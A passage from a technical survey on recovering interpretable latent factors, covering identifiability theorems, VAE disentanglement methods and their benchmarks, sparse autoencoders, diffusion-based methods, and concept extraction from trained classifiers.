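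ICA can determine the factors from unlabelled data if they are independent, but the concepts people care about often are not. In one example, an image classifier mistakes a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, because most of its training pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds. An explanation of this mistake has to separate "dark" from "jack-o'-lantern", although the two usually appear together.

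Leemann and colleagues therefore gave up on the statistics of the factors and turned to what each factor does to the pixels. Record how much each pixel changes when each factor changes very slightly. This gives a matrix, the Jacobian, with a row per pixel and a column per factor. They consider two conditions:

- **Disjoint mechanisms:** no pixel responds to more than one factor. The regions may differ from image to image.
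- **Independent mechanisms:** pixels may respond to several factors, but the columns are at right angles.

A grey disc on a white background nearly meets the disjoint condition for size and shade. A slight enlargement changes only the rim, and a slight darkening changes the interior and, to a small extent, the rim. The disc's horizontal and vertical positions do not meet the condition, because changing either one alters the same rim, but their columns are orthogonal.

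Both theorems also need what Leemann and colleagues call a faithful encoder, which keeps every factor as a direction and does not respond to changes in the image that no factor could cause. Given such an encoder and disjoint mechanisms, any full-rank M that makes the gradients of the new codes fall on separate pixels recovers the factors up to permutation and rescaling. This holds for any distribution of the factors, even if they are Gaussian and however strongly correlated they are. The theorem for independent mechanisms also requires that, between at least two images, the strengths of the factors' effects change by different ratios. The disc's position does not meet this requirement, because moving the disc sideways and moving it up always change the picture by equal amounts. Two diagonal movements would therefore satisfy the independence condition just as well.

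Experiments on two synthetic image sets confirmed that the two criteria work in different cases. In the first set, three bars changed shade and a fourth moved up and down, which satisfies the disjoint condition but not the ratio requirement. In the second, a single bar varied in colour, width and vertical position, which satisfies the independent condition but not the disjoint one. Each criterion recovered the factors perfectly on the set that satisfied its condition and failed on the other.

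In their experiments with trained encoders, Leemann and colleagues measured success by the DCI score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when codes and factors match one to one. They first resampled Shapes3D so that two factors were correlated, and searched the latent spaces of four kinds of VAE. They also trained a classifier with six codes on the same images. The table gives a selection of the results.

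| Latent space | Correlated factors | Original codes | PCA | ICA | Independent | Disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | floor and background colour | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DIP-VAE | floor and background colour | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| FactorVAE | orientation and size | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Classifier | none | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
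| Classifier | floor and background colour | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The disjoint criterion gave the best result in eleven of the twelve VAE cases, improving on the original codes by up to 29%. The exception was the FactorVAE row, where every method did worse than the original codes. For the classifier with uncorrelated factors, ICA did much better than the other methods, as its theorem would suggest. When all the factors were Gaussian and two were correlated, the new criteria scored about 0.145 higher than the β-VAE until the correlation passed 0.85. The advantage then disappeared, possibly because the encoder had merged the two factors.

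These are real gains, but a score of 0.64 is far below the perfect recovery in the theorem. Shapes3D only roughly satisfies either condition, and its encoders store some factors nonlinearly. On photographs of birds, where no list of factors exists, the disjoint criterion found a direction running from black birds to white ones. A user can check whether the gradients of the new codes fall on separate pixels, but not whether the true factors act on separate pixels, because that would require knowing the factors.

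Some theory also supports the assumption that factors lie along directions, at least for classifiers. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, suppose that the probability of each label depends on the factors through weighted sums, p(y|z) = softmax(W*z). Let n′ be the rank of W*, the number of independent combinations of factors that the labels reflect. If the encoder has at least n′ codes, every encoder that minimises the training loss is linear in the factors, apart from components that have no effect on the predicted labels. With fewer codes, the best encoder is in general nonlinear. They tested this with n′ = 8 and between 2 and 10 codes. A nonlinear encoder fitted better than a linear one with fewer than 8 codes, and both fitted almost perfectly with 8 or more. Leemann and colleagues' starting point is therefore reasonable for a wide enough classifier, as long as its labels follow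 such a rule.

Zhou and Klindt also prove that an encoder can reach the strongest class without a search afterwards. This requires exactly as many codes as factors, non-negative codes, a penalty on the codes' overall size, and non-negative factors that are exponentially distributed within each label.

### Adding observations

Premise 2 of the impossibility argument is that the method receives separate images and nothing else. Several theorems replace it.

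Suppose each image comes with a second observation u, such as a class label or the time it was taken. Suppose also that the factors are independent given u, but their distributions depend on it. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proved that a VAE whose assumed distribution of codes depends on u can recover the factors up to elementwise transformations and one linear map. It also showed that no such model is identifiable without u, whatever distribution it assumes for the codes.

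Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch the reason for the simplest case, in which factor i has the log density bᵢ(zᵢ) + λᵤᵢqᵢ(zᵢ) in group u, up to a constant. The log density of an image is the sum of these terms, plus one for how much the mixing function stretches space around that image. The stretching is the same in every group. Subtract group 0 from group u and it cancels:

log pᵤ(x) − log p₀(x) = Σᵢ (λᵤᵢ − λ₀ᵢ) qᵢ(zᵢ) + constant.

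Any two models that fit all the groups must agree on these differences. If there are more groups than factors and the groups vary enough, solving the equations shows that the qᵢ of one model are linear functions of those of the other. This leaves a linear problem, which ICA can often solve. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, likewise found that the linear map remains when the factors follow simple distributions and disappears when the distributions are complex enough. A user can count the groups and check whether the images differ between them, but cannot check whether the true factors are independent within each group.

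Time series help for a similar reason. If two factors develop independently, the current value of one is independent of each of the other's past values, and each time lag adds a constraint that a wrong solution is likely to violate. It is easy to measure whether recovered codes depend on their own past. But two joints of a robot arm under one controller would violate the independence assumption, and this would not necessarily be detectable from their codes.

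Pairs of related images are perhaps the most practical addition. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem about pairs that share some factors, without any record of which ones.

The d factors z₁, …, z_d are independent and have the same continuous distribution. Each pair of images shares a random set S of d − k factors. The first image is x₁ = g*(z), and the second is x₂ = g*(z′), where z′ has the same values as z for the factors in S and new, independent values for the other k.

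**Assumptions.** For every factor i, there is a positive probability that i is the only element two independent draws of S share. The function g* is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse. k is fixed and known, and the number of pairs is unlimited.

**Conclusion.** If a model satisfies these assumptions and reproduces the distribution of pairs p(x₁, x₂), its codes match the factors one to one, up to reordering and an elementwise transformation.

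In the circles example, pairs distinguish the aligned codes from the rotated ones. If two circles have the same shade but different sizes, only one aligned code changes, but both rotated codes do. A model with k = 1 allows only one code to change, so it rules out the rotated codes.

The condition on S is stricter than it looks. With six factors, as in Shapes3D, two sets of five shared factors overlap in at least four, so they can never have just one in common. Taken literally, the theorem applies only when at least three of the six factors change between the images, although the motivating examples are scenes in which few things change.

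A user will rarely know k either, so Locatello and colleagues estimate it separately for each pair. They compare the encoder's output distributions for the two images, code by code, and treat a code as shared if the difference is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences. They concede that the theorem's assumptions may fail in practice, and their experiments are a better reason to use the method. After training over 15,000 models on five image sets, they report that such pairs reliably produce separated codes.

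Shu and colleagues prove that hand-chosen pairs do not necessarily guarantee more than labels do. Pairs matched on one factor, or ranked by it, guarantee only that factor's consistency. Adding pairs matched on all the other factors guarantees that the factor is disentangled.

### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) for a large language model produces codes with far more entries than the model's vectors have dimensions. A sparsity assumption might restore uniqueness. Each vector is f(x) = Az(x), where A has M columns, one direction per feature, and at most K of the M entries of z(x) are active at once.

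If the dictionary of directions is known, a vector has at most one decomposition into K directions when the dictionary's spark exceeds 2K. The spark is the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent. If a vector had two such decompositions, subtracting one from the other would give a linear dependence among at most 2K directions, which contradicts the condition. For example, three arrows in a plane, no two of them parallel, have a spark of 3. Every decomposition is unique if only one arrow is active at a time, but any point in the plane has several decompositions if two can be active.

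When the dictionary must also be learned, results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a proof that an SAE with exactly k active directions and no reconstruction error has a spark above 2k, which makes its features unique. Real SAEs, however, have some reconstruction error. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that SAEs recover the true features in general only if these are extremely sparse, and otherwise some shrink or vanish. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) treats the number of features as unknown, as it is in practice, and proves uniqueness for the smallest set that accounts for the data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) drops the assumption that sparse features generated the data, and studies only what any optimal dictionary must look like.

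Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, require that two training runs on the same data give the same directions and the same codes, which a user can test. They prove that the same directions do not guarantee the same codes, because a fixed dictionary can allow several equally good codes for one input, as with the three arrows.

Their positive theorem replaces the spark, which is impractical to compute for thousands of directions, with a condition on combinations that actually occur. Take the directions active for either of two inputs. Any code z that uses only these must satisfy

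(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

where D is the dictionary and δ is small, so the directions are close to perpendicular. If this holds, features occur in varied enough combinations, and the reconstruction error is low for every input, then two runs nearly agree on both directions and codes, up to order and sign.

In an artificial test with 4,096 true directions in 768 dimensions, matched directions from two standard SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.61, and their sets of active directions overlapped by 11%. When Nelson and colleagues allowed negative codes, added a penalty based on their condition and used a more powerful encoder, the figures rose to 0.999 and 99.7%. The same changes brought no improvement on the internal vectors of Pythia-160M, a small language model, where similarity went from 0.81 to 0.80 and overlap from 40% to 38%. Allowing negative codes alone raised the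 figures to 0.87 and 63%. Nelson and colleagues attribute the failure of the combined changes to the optimisation, but the result would look much the same if Pythia's vectors were not sparse sums of fixed directions.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such directions exist. They prove that if every combination of K features occurs, with varied enough strengths, then any dictionary that is smaller than the original and describes every vector exactly must use at least 2K directions for some input. Every exact dictionary needs at least K directions for some input, and one that matches the original in size and K must be the original. Replacing the words "tree" and "sidewalk" with "sidewalktree", for example, saves a word until someone has to describe a tree in a field, which then takes both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". The assumption that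 every combination occurs is unrealistic, since no text is about poodles without being about dogs, but a further theorem on learned dictionaries covers such hierarchies.

That theory also predicts that SAEs too small to hold every feature will still find the most common ones, and Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 directions had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Between SAEs trained on different bodies of text, 26–59% of features matched, whereas PCA directions mostly did not match at all, and their match rate never exceeded 15%. PCA gives the same result every time on the same data, so agreement across different data is a much harder test than agreement between runs. Under the theory, some features go unmatched because the bodies of text differ in content. This is plausible, but without a list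 of the true features, it is hard to rule out that some of the unmatched ones are artefacts of training.

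## Training autoencoders to separate factors without labels

The best-known methods for separating factors train a variational autoencoder (VAE) on individual unlabelled images, with a penalty on its codes. They do not use the additional observations that make the factors identifiable. The impossibility theorem guarantees that such a method fails on some data, but experiments are needed to determine whether it fails on ordinary images.

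### The objective of a VAE

Where an ordinary autoencoder gives one number for each code, the encoder of a VAE gives two, a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ. During training, the VAE draws each code at random from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and the decoder has to rebuild the image from these noisy values. For each image x, training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

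Here q(z|x) is the distribution of codes that the encoder assigns to x, and p(z), the prior, is a set of independent standard normals. The first term is high when the decoder gives the true image a high probability, so it rewards good reconstruction. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/p) over draws from q, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. For a VAE it equals

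½ Σ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1).

A code with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image incurs no penalty, but it is noise that gives the decoder no information about the image. A code with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 is fairly precise and incurs a penalty of 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. Training therefore makes a code precise only if the precision improves reconstruction by more than the penalty.

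### What the variants penalise

The variants differ in which part of the KL term they act on. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. The log ratio of q(z|x) to p(z) is the log ratio of q(z|x) to q(z) plus that of q(z) to p(z), so the average KL term over all images is

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The first part is the information that the codes carry about the image, and the second is the distance of the codes' overall distribution from the prior. Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020), in *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, set out a further split, which comes from the designers of the β-TCVAE:

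KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) = KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

The first term on the right is the total correlation, which is zero exactly when the codes are independent. The other term measures how far each code, taken alone, is from a standard normal. Two normally distributed codes with correlation ρ have a total correlation of −½ log(1 − ρ²). This is 0.83 for a correlation of 0.9 and grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

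| Method | Change to the VAE objective |
|---|---|
| β-VAE | multiplies the KL term by β, usually above 1 |
| AnnealedVAE | replaces the KL term with γ·\|KL − C\| and raises C during training |
| FactorVAE, β-TCVAE | add a penalty on the total correlation |
| DIP-VAE-I | adds a penalty if the codes' means are correlated or their variances differ from 1 |
| DIP-VAE-II | adds the same penalty for the sampled codes, noise included |

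A larger β pushes the codes towards the independent prior but also reduces the information they carry, which makes reconstructions worse. AnnealedVAE deliberately limits this information, then gradually raises the limit, C, during training. At first the codes can carry very little, so the network should concentrate on the factor that most improves the reconstruction. As C rises, the codes have room for the next factor. The FactorVAE paper argued that reducing the information was neither necessary nor desirable, so its method penalises only the dependence between codes.

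Total correlation is hard to compute because it depends on the codes of every image in the dataset. FactorVAE trains an extra network to distinguish real code vectors from shuffled ones, in which each code comes from a different image. If the codes are independent, shuffling changes nothing and the network does no better than chance. β-TCVAE estimates total correlation with a formula that needs only the current batch of images. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020) found in *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* that such batch formulas become less accurate as the number of codes grows.

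If the circles' size and shade follow standard normal distributions, rotating the aligned codes leaves their distribution unchanged, so none of these penalties can distinguish the aligned codes from the rotated ones.

### The large study

Locatello and colleagues compared the six methods in the table (counting the two forms of DIP-VAE separately) under equal conditions. They tested each method at six regularisation strengths (values of β, γ or the corresponding weight) on eight datasets, which were the five labelled image sets and three harder versions of dSprites. They trained each combination with 50 random seeds, which determine the network's starting weights and other random choices. All 14,400 models had ten codes and the same architecture, optimiser and batch size. The researchers fixed the whole plan in advance and used the labels only for scoring. Repeating the study would take one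 graphics processor almost three years.

The protocol remains in use. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) follows it on Cars3D and Shapes3D, with ten seeds and six values of β from 1 to 16.

No method was consistently better than the others. Their scores overlapped heavily, and a model with a poorly chosen regularization strength often beat one with a good strength because of its random seed. When Locatello and colleagues tried to predict each model's score from how it was trained, the objective alone explained 37% of the variance on average, and the objective and regularization strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% was due to the seed.

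These percentages depend on the strengths the study tested, and Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that a different range might have favoured some methods. Even so, when someone compares two objectives with only one or two runs of each, any difference in the scores is likely to be due to chance.

### Independent samples, correlated means

The penalties had their intended effect on the codes that the VAE samples during training. Locatello and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the codes of 10,000 images and computed its total correlation. For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, the total correlation fell on every dataset as the penalty strength increased.

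But people who use a trained VAE normally discard the noise and use the means as the representation. For the same two methods, the total correlation of the means rose with the strength of the penalty. The main exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises correlation between the means.

Cheng and colleagues explain how this can happen with an example of two codes. The mean of the first code has variance 1, and the mean of the second is a tenth of the first mean. The means are perfectly correlated, so their total correlation is infinite. The sampled codes add noise to these means, with variance 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second. Their covariance is still 0.1, but each now has variance 1.01, so their correlation is only about 0.1 and their total correlation is about 0.005. Cheng and colleagues also prove that, for normally distributed means, the total correlation of the samples can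 stay below a fixed bound however strongly the means depend on each other, as long as the noise stays within fixed limits.

In this example, the decoder receives almost nothing from the smaller code. But a score that bins each code's values over that code's own range would remove the difference in scale and count the smaller code as a full copy of the larger one.

Cheng and colleagues add a penalty on the noise, so that the samples stay close to the means and a penalty on either also acts on the other. This gave means with much lower total correlation. But Locatello and colleagues found no consistent relation between total correlation and the disentanglement scores, so lower total correlation does not imply better separation. This is expected if rotated codes can also be independent.

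### Choosing a model without labels

Because the results depend heavily on regularization strength and random seed, a user has to train many models and choose one. Locatello and colleagues tested whether the reconstruction error, the KL term, the full objective or the total correlation of the samples could guide this choice without labels. Some of these correlated with the disentanglement scores in some cases, but none did so reliably.

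They also tested whether good settings carry over. In each of 10,000 trials, they drew a dataset, a score and a seed at random, and found the method and strength with the best result. They then compared that setting with a random one on a different seed. The table shows how often the selected setting did at least as well.

| | Same dataset | Another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
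| Another score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Choosing at random would give about 50%. Reaching 81.9% requires labels for the dataset in question, and a user who has them would do better to use them in training. A more realistic user would tune a method on a labelled dataset such as dSprites and then apply it to new images, which corresponds to 59.6%. The advantage over random choice almost disappears if the score also fails to match what the user cares about. Settings transferred well from dSprites to its coloured version, but not between datasets that look different. Even with the best setting, some random seeds give good results and others give bad ones, and the user still has to tell them apart.

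### Why the codes line up at all

Some of these models do separate the factors well, which is surprising because rotating the codes seems to leave their objective unchanged. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this separation to the encoder's noise. Standard VAEs draw the noise in each code independently, probably because this is convenient to compute, and this makes the objective depend on the choice of axes. If the noise could have any shape, one could rotate the codes and let the decoder undo the rotation without changing the objective's value.

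In practice, a VAE's codes divide into passive ones, which are nearly pure noise and which the decoder ignores, and active ones, whose σⱼ is far below 1. For the active codes, the KL term depends on the noise almost entirely through −log σⱼ². More noise lowers this cost but blurs the reconstruction. If Jⱼ is the change in the pixels per unit of code j, the blurring adds an average squared error of about

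Σ σⱼ²‖Jⱼ‖².

In the circles example, size and shade might change the picture in directions at right angles to each other, with ‖J‖² equal to 16 for size and 1 for shade. Fixing σ₁²σ₂² at 0.0001 holds the KL penalty constant. With aligned codes, the error is smallest when the noise variance is 0.0025 for size and 0.04 for shade, which gives 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. With codes rotated by 45 degrees, ‖J‖² is 8.5 for both, and the smallest error is 0.17, with a variance of 0.01 for each. The aligned codes reconstruct the image better for the same KL penalty, so training favours them.

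Rolínek and colleagues show in general that reducing this error pushes the columns Jⱼ towards being perpendicular to each other, much as PCA picks perpendicular directions. PCA does this once for the whole dataset, whereas a VAE does it locally, around each image.

The VAE also shares PCA's weakness. If size and shade changed the picture equally strongly, the rotated codes would give the same error as the aligned ones, and training would not favor either. The same problem arises with a disc's horizontal and vertical positions.

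The mechanism therefore finds the right factors only on suitable datasets. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) argues that the standard image sets are suitable because the distances between their images, as measured by the reconstruction loss, happen to reflect the factors. To test this, the researchers built a dataset in which pixel distances did not reflect the factors, and leading VAEs failed to separate the factors. When the researchers changed the reconstruction loss so that distances matched the factors again, the VAEs separated them. The researchers conclude that disentanglement in VAEs is "largely accidental" and that the usual focus on penalties is misplaced.

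I find this more convincing than the view that VAEs discover the true factors or that the impossibility theorem makes VAEs hopeless.

 It accounts both for the good models in the large study and for the failure of their settings to transfer between datasets.

### Choosing runs that agree

If a dataset favours one set of axes, successful runs should find the same codes, up to order and sign, while unsuccessful runs should be rotated in various ways. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* turns this idea into a method called Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR):

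1. Train several VAEs with the same settings and different seeds.
2. For each pair, measure how similar every active code of one is to every active code of the other, ignoring sign.
3. For each code, square its highest similarity and divide by the sum of its similarities. Average the results over the codes of both models.
4. Give each model the median of its pairwise results.

When two runs both learn separate codes for size and shade, each code has a similarity of 1 with its match in the other run and 0 with the other code, so the runs score 1. Rotating one run's codes by 45 degrees makes every similarity about 0.71 and lowers the score to 0.35.

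On dSprites and Shapes3D, the average rank correlation between UDR and four label-based scores was 0.54, or 0.60 when the comparisons included models with different settings. The label-based scores correlated with each other at 0.67, so UDR came close without using labels. A model can also score well on UDR with any description of colour on which the runs agree, such as hue and saturation or red, green and blue, whereas label-based scores reward only the description used in the labels.

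However, runs can agree without having separated the factors correctly. If a dataset's pixel distances favour the wrong axes, every run may learn the same mixture of factors and score highly. UDR also doesn't penalise a model for leaving factors out, and it can't identify a single good model among bad ones.

Estermann and colleagues used UDR to steer the training of a population of VAEs, repeatedly replacing low-scoring models with altered copies of high-scoring ones. The models reliably learned the few factors that change the most pixels, then stopped learning and missed the rest. One such model scored 0.90 on UDR but only 0.21 on DCI.

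They solved this by repeating the process. They used the learned codes to label the images, then trained new VAEs on a subset in which those codes hardly varied, so that the new VAEs had to learn something else. Finally, they trained one model on the collected labels. On dSprites and Shapes3D, this model beat earlier unsupervised methods and almost matched a version trained with the true labels.

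### Labels from a vision-language model

Another way to choose between models is to generate labels automatically. Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, labelled video with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words. They used it to describe how pairs of clips differed, then grouped the answers into factors such as hair colour and lighting. They also used the model to list the possible values of each factor, assign one to every clip, and check whether an edit to the codes had changed the intended factor.

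On 100 samples from VoxCelebOne, a collection of videos of people talking, its labels matched human labels 100% of the time for sex, 92% for background, 84% for hair colour, 81% for hair style, 72% for lighting and 63% for shirt colour. On two artificial datasets, its ranking of disentanglement methods was almost identical to the ranking based on the true labels, but the comparison involved only six methods and simple images.

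These labels still come from a model that learned from human descriptions, so a choice based on them is not strictly unsupervised. They also cover only properties that people commonly put into words, though that may be an advantage for someone who wants recognisable concepts.

The methods did less well than the labelling. When Barami and colleagues trained their own best model on the talking faces, its reconstructions were blurry, and changing the sex of a face also changed the background. On a dataset of air-quality measurements, where the vision-language model was not used, a plain VAE tied for first place with a score of only 0.42. They took this as a sign that current methods are weak outside images.

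### Restricting the values of a code

In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) tried to replace the accidental bias of the VAE with a deliberate one. They let each code take only ten values, which the network learns separately for each code, and round the encoder's output to the nearest permitted value before it reaches the decoder. Two codes therefore give a grid of 100 points. Shifting one permitted value moves a whole row of the grid and affects many images, which encourages the network to give each value a consistent meaning. A grid also has definite axes, unlike a round cloud of normally distributed codes.

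The grid alone does not force the model to separate the factors. If size and shade each take two values, for example, the model can still encode shade and the product of the two. Hsu and colleagues therefore added unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large network weights. They conjecture that the simplest mapping from the grid to the images will be close to the true one.

The autoencoder QLAE averaged 0.76 across four image sets on a modularity score based on mutual information, compared with 0.59 for β-VAE and 0.58 for β-TCVAE. It scored 0.95 on Shapes3D but only 0.61 on photographs from the MPI3D robot rig. Its average fell to 0.63 without weight decay and to 0.68 when all codes shared the same ten values.

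Hsu and colleagues worry that they may have fitted their method to the benchmarks, in which the true factors, like QLAE's codes, take a limited number of values. QLAE did represent factors with up to 40 values by spreading them over several codes, but this does not show how it would handle continuous factors. Hsu and colleagues also tuned each method separately on each dataset, which would require labels if they chose the settings by disentanglement score.

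In *Disentanglement in Difference*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) aim for each code to change the image in its own way, rather than for the codes to be independent. They train a generator that turns codes into images, change one code at a time, and have another network summarise how the image changed. Training pushes the summaries for different codes apart. They report better scores than earlier methods on dSprites and Shapes3D. Unlike pairs of real images that share a factor, their before-and-after pairs come from the generator and contain no new information about the data, so any success must again come from a bias that suits the dataset.

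### Diffusion and flow models

The highest-scoring methods of 2025 and 2026 use much stronger decoders. In a diffusion autoencoder, the encoder summarises an image as a set of short vectors called tokens, and the decoder uses them to remove noise from a corrupted copy of the image. EncDiff (2024) passes the tokens to the decoder by cross-attention, so each region of the image can use different tokens. It adds no penalty to separate the tokens.

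In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the decoder to predict the velocity that carries random noise towards the image. They divide this velocity among the tokens at each location and penalise overlap between the shares. In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) introduce SteeringDRL, which keeps the diffusion autoencoder but changes how it trains. The table gives average DCI scores for disentanglement. The scores for the older methods and for DyGA, a diffusion method from 2025, come from Chi and colleagues' paper. MPI3D-toy is the crudely rendered version of MPI3D.

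| Method | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D-toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| EncDiff | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| DyGA | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Chi and colleagues, 20 tokens | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Chi and colleagues, 30 tokens | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SteeringDRL, 20 tokens | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

The improvement over the VAEs is large, and Shapes3D is nearly solved. Cross-attention seems to account for much of the improvement. When Chi and colleagues replaced it with a mechanism that applies the tokens to the whole image at once, their score on MPI3D-toy fell from 0.71 to 0.44. Removing the overlap penalty lowered it only to 0.64. The comparison with VAEs is not entirely fair, because these methods work on images that a pretrained network has already compressed, and Chi and colleagues apply PCA to large representations before scoring them.

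Even with better decoders, the random seed still affects how well a model separates factors. Rasal and colleagues trained a small diffusion autoencoder on Shapes3D with 25 seeds. The runs split into two groups early in training, though all ended with similar reconstruction quality. In one group, reconstruction improved quickly and the factors stayed mixed. In the other, reconstruction and separation improved together more slowly, and the final disentanglement was higher.

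Rasal and colleagues suspected that the decoder was relying too little on the tokens. Its skip connections carry fine detail from its early layers straight to its late ones, so it can restore much of the image without them. They added gates that keep these connections almost closed at the start of training. They also began with lightly corrupted images and widened the range of noise over the first 32,000 steps, because the noise levels used early in training affected which group a model ended up in.

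With ten tokens and ten seeds, these changes raised the average DCI score on Shapes3D from 0.83 to 0.93 and reduced the standard deviation across seeds from 0.10 to 0.04. On MPI3D-toy, the average fell from 0.63 to 0.60. On Cars3D, it rose from 0.21 to 0.53, but so did the standard deviation, from 0.04 to 0.11, so a user without labels still has to identify the good runs.

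## Searching a trained latent space for concepts

Retraining a large classifier or language model with a separation penalty is expensive, and it produces a different model from the one people want to understand. Researchers who study existing models therefore search the latent space for concepts without changing it.

Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *INTERPRETO*, present a software library for doing this with language models. It follows four steps, which most methods for images share:

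1. Split the model in two at some layer, run a dataset through the first part and record the vectors that come out, called activations.
2. Build a concept space from the activations, with one code per concept.
3. Give each code a meaning that a person can read.
4. Estimate how much each concept contributes to the output of the model's second part.

The fourth step is there because a model can represent a concept without using it. A classifier's latent space may have a direction for sky even if moving along it never changes whether the classifier recognises a ship.

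### Rebuilding activations from a dictionary

Put the activations of n inputs into a matrix X, one per row. The second step approximates this matrix as a product:

X ≈ ZD.

The rows of D are directions in the latent space, and together they form the dictionary. Each row of Z holds one input's codes, which are the amounts of each direction used to rebuild its activation. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the main search methods all minimise the squared error ‖X − ZD‖² and differ only in the constraints they place on Z and D.

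Those requirements largely determine which concepts a method finds, so each method's constraint amounts to an assumption about what a concept is. For any invertible matrix M, the codes ZM and the directions M⁻¹D give the same product as Z and D, so the error is the same for the aligned circles and the rotated ones.

| Method | Constraint | What a concept is |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | each input has a single code of 1, and the rest are 0 | a cluster of similar inputs, represented by their average |
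| PCA | the directions are perpendicular | a direction along which activations vary a lot |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | Z and D have no negative entries | a part that adds to an activation and never subtracts from it |
| Sparse autoencoder | a trained network computes Z, and few codes are active for each input | a direction that only some inputs use |

To see how much the constraint matters, suppose a classifier turns each crop of a photograph into three numbers. Its direction for stripes is (2, 0, 1), and its direction for grass is (0, 1, 1).

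| Crop | Activation | Stripes | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| zebra's flank | (2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| meadow | (0, 2, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| zebra in a meadow | (2, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the sum of one unit of each direction. With two directions, NMF recovers this table exactly, and the non-negative solution is unique apart from reordering and rescaling. This uniqueness depends on having a crop of the flank alone. Without it, (2, 1, 2) could itself be a direction, making "zebra in a meadow" a single concept.

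k-means with two clusters groups the flank with the zebra in the meadow. The centre of that cluster is (2, 0.5, 1.5), so the grass in the third crop has disappeared, and the centre for stripes contains some grass. PCA, applied here without first subtracting the average, rebuilds all three crops perfectly. But its directions are (0.55, 0.44, 0.71), which mixes stripes with grass, and (0.76, −0.60, −0.22), which is roughly stripes minus grass. The meadow gets codes of 2.29 and −1.65, and it is hard to say what a negative amount of the second direction would look like.

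The same trade-offs appear in real networks. Fel and colleagues applied the three methods to the last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier, on ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. PCA had the lowest relative error at 0.54, followed by NMF at 0.57 and k-means at 0.66. The share of codes that were zero was 0% for PCA, 44% for NMF and 95% for k-means. PCA also does not capture whatever does not vary. For example, if every picture of a dog contains the dog's head, PCA may leave the head out of an explanation of the class "dog".

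### Clusters of image pieces

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which explains an image classifier one class at a time. ACE cuts each of 50 images from the class at three resolutions, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so the pieces range from textures to whole objects. It then enlarges each segment to the classifier's usual input size, records the activation it produces, clusters the activations with k-means and discards segments far from the centre of their cluster.

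ACE ranks the clusters by TCAV score, which is the fraction of the class's images for which moving the activations slightly towards the concept makes the class more likely. Some rankings were predictable, such as the importance of the lettering on a police van. For basketball, the players' jerseys ranked above the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 training images from that class and found jerseys in 48.

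They also tested whether these concepts are enough for the classifier to recognize a class. They pasted pieces of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the classifier assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class. This is good evidence that the clusters contain things the classifier responds to. It also suggests that the classifier can often recognize these classes without the parts being in their usual arrangement.

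### Parts that add up

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, replaced ACE's k-means with NMF, so that one piece of an image can contain several concepts. They also replaced the segments with rectangular crops, because ACE fills the area around each segment with a uniform value and the classifier may respond to that fill. NMF requires activations without negative entries, which many networks guarantee with a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

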